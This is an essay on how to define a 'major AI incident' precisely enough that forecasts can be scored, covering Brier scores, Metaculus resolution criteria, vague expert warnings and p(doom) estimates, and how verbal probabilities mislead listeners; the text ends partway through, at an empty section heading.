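# Defining a major AI incident so that forecasts can be scored

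## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

A major AI incident is an event in which AI causes harm large enough to pass a threshold set in advance. People often predict such incidents, but their predictions are hard to check afterwards because the result can depend on what they meant by "AI", "causes" and "large enough", which few of them specify. Weather forecasters, political scientists and operators of online forecasting platforms have had the same problem with rain, wars and elections, and their solutions apply to AI with little change.

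Before anyone can score a forecast, it needs a specific event, a deadline and a probability. "There is a 20% chance that an AI system will cause at least 100 deaths in a single accident before January 1, 2030" has all three, although "cause" and "single" still need more precise definitions. "AI will cause a catastrophe" has a vague event and no deadline or probability. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an everyday example. "Will Congress do a good job?" is no use as a question. "Will Congress' approval rating be above 40% on December 1, 2026?" is much better, and a version that names the newspaper tracker whose next update will settle the question is better still.

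### The Brier score

The usual yardstick comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed grading rain forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. For a yes/no question, forecasters now write it like this:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

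Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice today's. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which is better than the 0.42 for forecasting 30% every time, because they distinguished wet days from dry ones.

The error is squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 80% but announces a probability of q, the expected score is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which simplifies to 0.16 + (q − 0.8)². This is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.8. Rounding up to 100% raises the expected score from 0.16 to 0.20. Brier criticized forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

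All of this assumes that somebody can record the outcome as 1 or 0. Suppose a forecaster gave 80% to "a major AI incident before 2030". In 2029 a hospital chain's AI triage system puts patients in the wrong order, and 40 people die over several months. Some readers would call that a major AI incident. Others would say that the nurses should have caught the error, or that 40 deaths over several months are many small accidents. The forecaster's reasoning is the same either way, but the forecast scores 0.04 if the deaths count as a major incident, which is far better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, and 0.64 if they don't, which is far worse.

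| Stated probability | Score if the event counts | Score if it does not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The gap grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. Forecasts of rare disasters tend to fall near the top row of the table, so a disagreement about definitions can affect their scores the most.

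### Why one outcome says little

Events forecast at 80% should fail to happen one time in five, so a single miss doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that the ideal answer to a forecasting question would be a probability reflecting the real uncertainty about the future, while the outcome is only "a single draw" from that probability. It therefore takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

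Telling a better forecaster from a slightly worse one can take hundreds of questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) works out a simple case in which every event has a true probability of 50%. One forecaster knows this, and another is off by ten percentage points every time. The error worsens the score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. The worse forecaster therefore still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

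*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study for the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave similarly discouraging results with a different scoring rule. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. One commenter asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions cannot reveal it. The author replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter, which seems right for a decision-maker.

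With enough forecasts, we can assess a forecaster's calibration and discrimination separately. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) explained that a forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Discrimination is the skill of giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster who only ever says 40% or 60% can be perfectly calibrated and still, in Tetlock's words, be "not very interesting".

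There will hopefully never be 400 major AI incidents to grade forecasters on, so each resolution (the decision, after the fact, on how a question came out) matters more. If a resolver gets one answer wrong among 50 forecasts of 80%, the average score changes by 0.012. By MacKay's arithmetic, that is slightly more than the expected penalty for being ten points off on all 50.

### What a forecasting question contains

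On Metaculus, thousands of people put probabilities on future events. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* divide a question into a title, a background section that explains the subject, resolution criteria, and fine print for the tedious detail. The resolution criteria are the written rules by which the resolver decides the answer. They should point to a resolution source, ideally figures that a reliable body publishes regularly, and to a fallback in case that body stops publishing them.

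A question also has three dates. Forecasting begins on the open date, and nobody can change a forecast after the close date. The resolution date is when the answer should be known, but it is often a guess and isn't binding, so the text of the question has to state the real deadline.

Only a question's resolution criteria determine its answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the words differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus moderators also use a checklist. Dates should be absolute, sums of money should generally allow for inflation when the deadline is ten or more years away, and the title should match the criteria. A question with "AI catastrophe" in the title and a threshold of ten injuries in the criteria would fail that last check.

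AI forecasters work from the same information. The prompt printed in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training language models on forecasting, gives the model the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date. It also includes this warning: "A forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning."

The question writer also has to decide whether the forecast is about what a source reports or what actually happens. A question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about the announcement itself. But a question about whether a year will be the hottest on record according to NASA is about the temperature, with NASA's data serving as the measure. Metaculus assumes that a question is about what actually happens unless its author specifies otherwise.

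For AI, the obvious candidates for a source are the incident databases, which collect reported cases in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm" (Our World in Data, 2026). Booth (2026) describes the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The database's editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, because computer science has no definition of AI as clear as aviation's definitions. The questions "Will the database list an event with 100 deaths?" and "Will AI kill 100 people in one event?" could therefore have different answers because of a missed report or a change in the editors' rules.

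A yes/no question on Metaculus can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled, and Metaculus doesn't score forecasts on questions that resolve in either of the last two ways. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for example if a power grid fails, 200 people die, and investigators never establish whether an AI controller or a worn relay started it. Annulled is for questions that are themselves unclear even though the facts are known, because the author failed to foresee the case or relied on an assumption that no longer holds. This could happen if everyone agreed that an AI controller caused the blackout, but the criteria required a death toll from an agency that no longer exists and the author had ruled out any substitute.

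Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled. They also built an automated system for writing questions, and an expert who checked 100 of them found three that needed to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. Annulling unclear questions is fair to forecasters, but for rare events it may discard much of the evidence, because borderline disasters are the most likely to be annulled.

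### The clairvoyance test

A quick way to find such faults before anyone forecasts is to imagine giving the question to someone who can see the future, and to check whether they could answer it without asking what you meant. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, described this idea in *Decision Analysis* (1988) as a check that "we know what we are talking about". Howard's clairvoyant can read every future newspaper and every instrument. In a later version, the clairvoyant has no judgment, and so can count deaths and dollars but cannot tell you whether an accident was "serious".

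Metaculus credits the test to Tetlock and lists questions that don't easily pass it, including "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" There is no agreed way to tell one AI goal from another. Some published questions have the same weakness. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that the attack use large language models "in some important way" before 2025. It resolved No. If attackers had used a chatbot to polish their phishing emails in a large attack, the resolver would have had to decide what "important" meant when forecasters' scores already depended on the answer.

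A question can pass the test and still be a bad one. *Best practices for question writing* gives an example, adapted from the Good Judgment Project, that asked whether an incident would cause loss of life in the South China Sea. The question was meant to capture a military clash, but it would also have resolved Yes if a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat. The guide also warns against thresholds so high or low that the answer is obvious in advance, and against questions that reward dishonesty. For example, a forecaster asked whether the world will end has an incentive to enter the lowest probability allowed, because nobody would be left to receive the reward for a higher one.

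Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care about whether the Eurozone is stable, but forecasting tournaments have to use narrower questions that can be scored, such as one about Spanish bond yields. He suggests asking a cluster of small, checkable questions that together bear on the large one. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a series of separate Chinese naval moves might not add up to an aggressive China. Tetlock agreed, and said the cluster only changes the probability. The objection has some force for AI disasters. A hundred well-resolved questions about minor malfunctions would help identify who forecasts malfunctions well, but would be less useful for identifying who is right about catastrophe. The large event therefore needs its own definition.

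### The choices a definition has to make

*Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, defines both AI's causal role and the amount of harm in a few lines. It counts only harm that follows directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI. It excludes ordinary software bugs and simple narrow models such as speech recognition. The threshold is $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, with each death counting as $10 million.

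It is harder to decide what counts as one event. The question covers a single event and excludes cumulative damage from several incidents, yet one of its examples of a qualifying case is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. That could be one event because there was one chatbot, or 100 events because there were 100 conversations. Forecasters would disagree about whether a real case of this kind qualifies.

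The remaining choice is what evidence counts and who judges it. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a Metaculus question, asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved No in January 2025. This wording means the resolver doesn't need a forensic investigation, but it makes the outcome depend on what people believe caused the disaster, which can differ from the actual cause for years. A definition therefore has to specify whose attribution counts and by what date.

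## Predictions of AI disaster that cannot be scored

Most predictions of AI disaster come from lectures, columns and interviews, where nobody asks for resolution criteria. They can be vague about the event, the deadline or the probability, and many are vague about all three. One sentence in the private intelligence company Stratfor's 2006 forecast for Iran has all three problems: "The Iranian nuclear program crisis likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down." Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, ask whether a negotiated settlement would mean that Iran had backed down, that the other side had, or neither. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and people in a 1983 study took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%.

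If the event is vague, the resolver has to choose between 1 and 0 after the fact. If there is no deadline, the forecast can come true but can never fail. Niall Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) predicts an AI-enabled 9/11, along with the next global financial crisis and the next pandemic. There will almost certainly be another financial crisis, with or without AI, so predicting one without a date is not very informative. If the probability is vague, the Brier score cannot be calculated. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The event and the deadline are fairly clear, but a non-zero chance could be 90% or one in a billion.

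### The Hindenburg warning

In February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned that a "Hindenburg moment" for AI was very plausible. The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937. The fire killed 36 people and ended public interest in airship travel.

According to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), Wooldridge blames the commercial rush to get AI products to market. His two examples are a lethal software update for self-driving cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems, either of which he says could permanently damage public trust and stifle interest in the technology. It is unclear whether he is predicting the accident or the public reaction to it. People remember the Hindenburg for ending an industry rather than for its death toll, which many airliner crashes have exceeded. An AI accident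 that matched the Hindenburg's 36 deaths but had no effect on the industry would therefore not fit the comparison.

The warning has no deadline, and no date would be late enough to confirm that trust had been lost "permanently". Coverage of the warning also describes the disaster as anything from possible to certain. RNZ begins by saying that commercial pressure "could" lead to a disaster, and a few lines later reports Wooldridge's prediction that "one of these is going to happen". CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, lists a CNN segment broadcast on the day of Wooldridge's Royal Society lecture as *AI Race Making a "Hindenburg-Style Disaster a Real Risk"* (2026).

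Anyone scoring the warning would also have to decide which version to use. RNZ traces it to the lecture, but the abstract in the Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026) is about why chatbots are inconsistent and easily led, and does not mention a coming disaster. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) does not mention one either, and reports that Wooldridge stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI.

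The warning becomes scoreable if we split it up. Here is one way to do so:

1. **Deaths.** Will a single malfunction of an AI system, or a single attack carried out with one, kill at least 36 people before January 1, 2030, according to a government investigation published by the end of 2031?
2. **Investment.** Will Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together report less than half as much capital spending in 2027, 2028 or 2029 as in the year before?
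3. **Trust.** Will the share of US adults who tell the Pew Research Center that they are more concerned than excited about AI rise by at least 20 percentage points between two consecutive surveys published before January 1, 2030?

Suppose that in 2028 a faulty update makes one company's driverless cars misread a common road sign, and 60 people in a dozen cities die before the company can stop the fleet. Investigators blame the update. The four technology companies keep building data centers, because little of their spending depends on driverless cars, and the Pew figure rises by eight points. The question about deaths resolves Yes and the other two resolve No. A forecaster who took "very plausible" to mean 70% and applied it to all three would score 0.09 on deaths and 0.49 on each of the others. Wooldridge could reasonably claim to have been right, though a critic could fairly object that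 the AI industry was thriving.

The three questions could also resolve in other combinations. An attack that grounded the world's airlines for a week might kill nobody and still turn the public against AI. Investment could halve because interest rates rose, without any accident, so the three questions don't test Wooldridge's claim that the accident would cause the collapse. A fourth question could be whether, if the first resolves Yes, capital spending will halve within the following two years. This question is the closest to the original warning, but forecasts on it would be scored only if the accident happened, and even then the timing could be a coincidence.

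### The search for an AI Chernobyl

In *Where will AI strike first?*, a Spectator column, Sean Thomas (2026) looks for "the AI version of Chernobyl", meaning the first sign that AI is going badly wrong. He writes that the frontrunner for many pessimists is a market crash in which AI trading systems all sell in response to the same headline and trillions of dollars vanish. He compares it to the Flash Crash of 2010, but prices recovered most of their losses that same day. A resolver would need to know whether losses that are quickly recovered count.

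Thomas then considers self-driving cars that all fail in the same way, a deepfake video that starts a war, and an engineered virus, but chooses the collapse of the film, television and video-game industries "as we know them". He thinks this is "near-certain", "probably before 2030", because AI can produce almost the same product for a few hundred dollars. This would be an economic change spread over years, with no accident and perhaps no malfunction, since the AI would be doing what its users wanted. If Hollywood's revenue held up while half its workers lost their jobs, Thomas could say that the industry as we knew it had gone, and the studios could disagree by pointing to their revenue.

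Predictions of AI disaster often use a historical comparison in place of a definition. Timothy Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) uses a deliberate attack that killed tens of thousands of people. Chernobyl was an accident whose death toll ranges from a few dozen to many thousands, depending on how many later cancers are counted. Readers can tell from these names that the disaster will be famous, but not how many people it will kill or whether it will be deliberate.

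Thomas at least gives a date and a high probability, which most columnists don't. Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, says that high-status pundits are skilled at "appearing to go out on a limb". They describe a scenario so vividly that listeners think they predicted it, but they never specify the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood. Tetlock thinks this may be rational, because the world is full of surprises and a pundit who wants to keep the trust of like-minded followers needs room to explain them away.

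### An exact number for an undefined event

A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. The estimates can be very exact, but people define "doom" differently. Some mean human extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Axios reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

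The definition of doom can change a person's p(doom) severalfold. Someone might see a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, a further 5% chance that civilization collapses but some people survive, and a further 8% chance that humans lose control without either of those happening. That person's p(doom) is 2%, 7% or 15%, depending on which outcomes count as doom. Two people who both answer 15% may also disagree widely about the chance of extinction. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", while Garton Ash describes Musk's estimate as the chance of killer robots murdering us all, so we can't tell whether Amodei and Musk agree.

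Most statements of p(doom) also have no deadline. With a deadline, a forecast of doom could be proven wrong if the date passed without it. But if doom means extinction, nobody would be left to record that the forecast had come true. If it means loss of control, the person resolving the forecast might be unable to recognize it or to report it.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". He may be right, but the guesses still carry some information. If Yampolskiy and Musk had both only called AI a serious risk, nobody would have known that Yampolskiy thinks doom almost inevitable while Musk thinks it unlikely. Hinton's words are harder to interpret than his estimate of 10% to 20%. Garton Ash quotes him as saying "My intuition is, we're toast", and few readers would infer that estimate from the quote.

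### What people understand by "a fair chance"

American intelligence analysts discovered this problem in 1951. That March, an official estimate concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

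Kent's solution was to tie a few phrases to numbers:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

We can use these numbers to guess Thomas's forecast. If the collapse of Hollywood is almost certain to happen eventually, and will probably happen before 2030 if it happens at all, the chance of it happening by then is 0.93 × 0.75, or about 70%. But Thomas may have meant that it was near-certain by 2030. Kent noticed the same problem with phrases such as "we believe it likely". Multiplying 75% for "we believe" by 75% for "likely" gives 56%, but the writer almost never intends to lower the odds. The table is also less useful for rare disasters, because its lowest band stops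 at about 2% and it has no phrase for a 1% or 0.1% chance.

Some of Kent's colleagues thought the scheme gave language a false precision. He called them "poets", and admitted they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will ignore the definitions however carefully the writer follows them. Kent gave up on getting the chart printed in every estimate. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner were somewhat optimistic when they wrote, in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015), that the intelligence community had finally taken Kent's advice and replaced vague words with precise numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues note in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the official guidelines of 2015 still used seven verbal categories, each with a range of numbers, and that the key judgments of a 2017 assessment of Russian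 election interference used none of the approved terms.

The best-known misunderstanding came in 1961, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to Friedman and colleagues, the chiefs privately put the odds of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it was favorable, and the invasion failed.

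Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, asked financial advisers, political analysts and journalists at a workshop what probability the same phrase conveyed. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice what the chiefs had meant. Since the plan failed, the chiefs would get a Brier score of 0.02 from a reader who took the phrase to mean 15%, and 0.56 from one who took it to mean 75%. The workshop was a training exercise, not a controlled survey, but larger studies have found similar spreads. In one survey of 1,700 people, most put "real possibility" somewhere between 20% and 80%, a range as wide as the disagreement on Kent's board. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey for the CIA, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the other terms.

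"Could" and "might" are vaguer still. Kent listed both as synonyms for "possible", which he used for anything neither certain nor impossible. Tetlock points out that he can forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow and not be wrong if they don't, because "may" includes "may not".

### How much accuracy the words lose

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when their probabilities are made coarser. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that Tetlock led. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes/no questions, giving their answers as percentages. The researchers rounded each percentage to the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression would cover, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

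They tried several scales. One was the official seven-term scale, on which "even chance" means 45% to 55%. Another had three equal levels, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, so any forecast above 67% became 83%. The coarsest had two, because a phrase such as "we judge that" means only that something is more likely than not. On that scale a 2% forecast becomes 25%, and if the event doesn't happen, the forecast's score worsens from 0.0004 to 0.0625.

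| Forecasters | Average Brier score with percentages | Worse with seven official terms | Worse with three levels | Worse with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look so large partly because their scores were very low to begin with and partly because a few questions pull up the averages. On the median question, they lost 55% when forecasts were rounded to three levels and 142% when rounded to two. Still, rounding clearly loses the most information when the forecasters are the most skilled.

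The seven official terms reduce the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%, so words do little harm if everyone knows which numbers they stand for. The calculation assumes readers do know, since it gives them the midpoint of the correct range. Kennedy wasn't told which numbers the words stood for, and neither is someone who reads that an AI disaster is "very plausible", so the real losses are probably larger than the ones in the table.

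For rare disasters, the results are mixed. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 15% using seven equal ranges, superforecasters' scores got 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, the average score got 3% worse, but the median score improved very slightly. The difference between a forecast of 1% and one of 7% therefore means a lot when it comes from a superforecaster, but may mean very little when it comes from an ordinary forecaster.

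The study has limits that matter for AI. No forecaster was assigned to forecast in words. The researchers defend this by saying that verbal forecasts can't be scored, because there is no reliable way to tell whether "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. The forecasters were volunteers, and they made their predictions on average 76 days before the question closed, whereas forecasts of AI disaster usually look years ahead. The tournament's organizers had also written every question precisely enough to settle afterwards, so the figures measure only the effect of vague probabilities, not of vague events or missing deadlines.

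### Warnings meant to prevent the event

Wooldridge could say that he was giving a warning rather than a forecast, like someone who shouts that a child is about to run into the road and hopes to be wrong. If car companies read it, began testing each update on a few vehicles first, and so avoided a disaster, marking him wrong would penalize him because his warning worked. His account of the cause is useful even without a number, because a regulator who accepts that companies are rushing products to market can require more testing.

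Kent left room for warnings of this kind. He wanted analysts to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, hoping it would prompt readers to make contingency plans. But he said writers must never strengthen the word, as in "serious possibility", because that suggests an estimate they don't have. They must also use it rarely, because he thought readers would otherwise stop noticing it. "A real risk" and "very plausible" break the first rule, and columns that list five possible catastrophes break the second.

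Forecasters can also make a warning conditional, so that it can be scored without counting against them if people heed it and prevent the disaster. Wooldridge, for example, might give a 20% chance of a fatal mass failure by 2030 if companies keep updating whole fleets overnight, and a 3% chance if they update a few cars first. Only the forecast whose condition comes true would be scored. This takes more work than giving a single number, and the two groups of companies could differ in other ways, but the two estimates show companies how much heeding the warning might reduce the risk. In any case, the defense covers only people who say what might happen unless somebody acts, because anyone who says that a disaster is going to happen has made a forecast.

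### Scoring vague forecasts anyway

Lehner and colleagues argue for scoring imprecise forecasts, because most published forecasts are imprecise and forecasters would otherwise never learn how accurate they are. They took 14 documents about Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism, written by Stratfor, the defense publisher Jane's and the US intelligence agencies, and extracted 237 predicted events in nearly the original wording. Experienced readers estimated the probability that the document seemed to give each event, setting aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged these estimates. Separate raters who had not seen the documents researched whether each event had happened, so the forecasts could then be scored like any others.

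The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7, although one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. The raters resolved 187 of the 237 events. The forecasts were well calibrated, with the inferred probabilities differing from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. In Tetlock's earlier studies, experts who gave explicit numbers for clearly defined events were off by roughly 15 points.

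Discrimination was much weaker. The average inferred probability was 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't. Lehner and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of events than to the forecasters. Analysts write about hard cases and prefer to describe what they think will happen, so nearly every event in the documents has an inferred probability above 50%. Many of the readers knew how events had turned out, which could have influenced them. But for three documents, readers gave their probabilities at the start of the forecast period, and the results were no worse.

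The raters' reliability is a bigger worry. When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time. If each rater is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting that equal to 0.79 gives an a of about 0.88, and Lehner and colleagues found that correcting for errors at this rate barely changed their results. But two raters who read the same misleading newspaper reports would make the same mistakes, so their agreement would overstate their accuracy. The researchers also accepted one rater's answer when the other didn't know, which is how they concluded that outside actors had been a "major driver" of violence in Iraq.

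The method would suit a collection of a few hundred AI predictions better than a single famous one, because calibration can only be measured across many events. It leaves out conditional forecasts, so it would exclude many warnings. Where a document had no clear time period, the researchers chose one. They would have to do the same for Wooldridge's warning, and if they set a deadline of 2027, they could score it as a failure even if it came true in 2035.

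## How vague predictions affect people's sense of the risk

Vague predictions are hard to score, but they may also mislead the people who hear them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a prediction doesn't specify the event or the probability, listeners supply their own.
2. Nobody can show that the prediction was wrong, so nobody corrects what listeners came to believe.
3. Predictions of disaster often come with vivid scenarios, which seem likelier than they are.
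4. So people's sense of the risk drifts away from the actual risk.

Vague predictions could make people too alarmed, too complacent or more divided, and a survey that reports only averages can miss the division. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 20%, but half the public believes it is 1% and the other half believes it is 39%. The survey would report the correct average of 20%, even though everyone's estimate is off by 19 percentage points.

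### Listeners fill in the blanks

Kennedy's misreading of "a fair chance" was not unusual. Avalanche warnings are a good place to study such misreadings, because they are official warnings of a rare danger and researchers have rough estimates of the true risk. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked people who use Scotland's avalanche forecasts what the phrases in them mean. They also asked 19 of the 24 professionals who write the forecasts. These are the answers from the professionals and from the 112 users who, like them, answered in avalanches per 100 slopes:

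| Phrase | Users' average | Professionals' average | Professionals' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 28 | 23 | 2 to 50 |
| Likely | 50 | 48 | 8 to 64 |
| Very likely | 72 | 72 | 28 to 90 |

The averages are close, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. Some users put "very likely" below 10%, and others put it at 100%. More than half of the professionals took "likely" to mean 50% or less, so they don't agree on the words they publish. The form of the question also affected the users' average for "likely", which rose to 59% when users who answered in percentages or degrees of certainty were included.

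Users and professionals both greatly overestimated the danger. At "considerable", the third of five official danger levels, the median estimate of the chance of setting off an avalanche on a fresh slope was 50% in both groups, while an earlier risk analysis put it at 1% at most. They also underestimated how much the danger grows with each level. In that analysis, the chance rises about tenfold per level, but the users' median rose only from 50% to 70% between "considerable" and "high". A skier could therefore be too worried on an ordinary day and still react too little when the warning goes up a level.

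People who read the verbal scale used by the UN's climate panel overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average and "very likely" to mean 84%. European drug leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 0.1% of people.

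If people read warnings about AI in the same way, the direction of the error depends on how likely the speaker thinks catastrophe is. An expert who puts the chance at 0.1% and calls it "rare" would alarm people too much. Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost inevitable, would alarm them less than he intends if he called it "very likely".

Vagueness can also widen disagreement, because people tend to interpret vague statements in line with what they already think. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motives and worldviews affected which values they considered likely in an ambiguous numerical range. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. If a forecaster said that an AI failure could kill between 10 and 1,000 people, someone who distrusts technology companies might expect a toll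 near 1,000, and someone who works for one might expect a toll near 10.

There is less evidence about what event people imagine when a prediction doesn't specify one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI, when it could come from slow harms such as fake news and rising inequality. Another said that the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. A third complained that people expect AI to become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many movies. If experts associate such different events with "catastrophic risk from AI", the public probably does too.

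Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot in everyday situations, such as suggesting nut-free recipes for a guest with an allergy. Most participants knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but many were unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. People who hear "AI catastrophe" will probably worry too little if they think of a bad recipe, and may worry too much if they think of a movie.

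### Predictions that nobody corrects

When a forecast has a number and a date, listeners can learn from a year without an incident. Suppose a forecaster says the chance of a major AI incident is 20% a year, and a listener thinks this is as likely to be right as a rival estimate of 1%. The listener's own estimate is then 10.5%. Five years without an incident have a 33% chance of happening if the forecaster is right, and a 95% chance if the rival estimate is right. By Bayes' rule, after five such years the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 26%, and their estimate of the yearly risk to about 6%.

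If a forecaster says only that a major AI incident will happen sooner or later, five years without one are no reason to doubt the forecast, so listeners' alarm could last indefinitely. Vague reassurance is also hard to disprove. Someone who says that fears about AI are overblown can dismiss each accident as minor, and listeners who believe them may stay complacent indefinitely.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, describe a related habit called "elastic redefinition", in which analysts reinterpret a vague judgment afterwards to avoid criticism. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, notes that most national security agencies don't systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct their staff's biases. In that study, two minutes of training significantly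 reduced the officials' overconfidence in their own judgments, but people who hear someone else's forecast may be harder to correct.

Asking for numbers can also make people more overconfident. In one experiment by Friedman and colleagues, officials and members of the public judged statements about world affairs, some using percentages and others choosing among seven phrases. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, and the effect was largest among the people who were worst at the task. One possible reason is that a person who is nearly sure will write 95%, while the phrase "very likely" also covers 80%. Pundits who had to give numbers might therefore make more extreme forecasts at first, but we could then show them their errors.

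People can stop heeding a vague warning even if nobody can prove it wrong. Suppose a skier takes "likely" to mean a 70% chance of an avalanche on each slope, when the real chance is 10%, and crosses five slopes safely. At 70%, five safe crossings would happen only about once in 400 times, so the skier could reasonably conclude that the forecasters exaggerate. At 10%, they would happen 59% of the time. The warnings were accurate, but the skier now remembers them as five false alarms and may ignore the sixth.

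Vague warnings about AI could look like false alarms to people who expected a disaster soon, and so make them complacent. Precise warnings can look like false alarms too, if people remember that a forecaster predicted a disaster but forget that the stated chance was only 20%.

### Vivid scenarios

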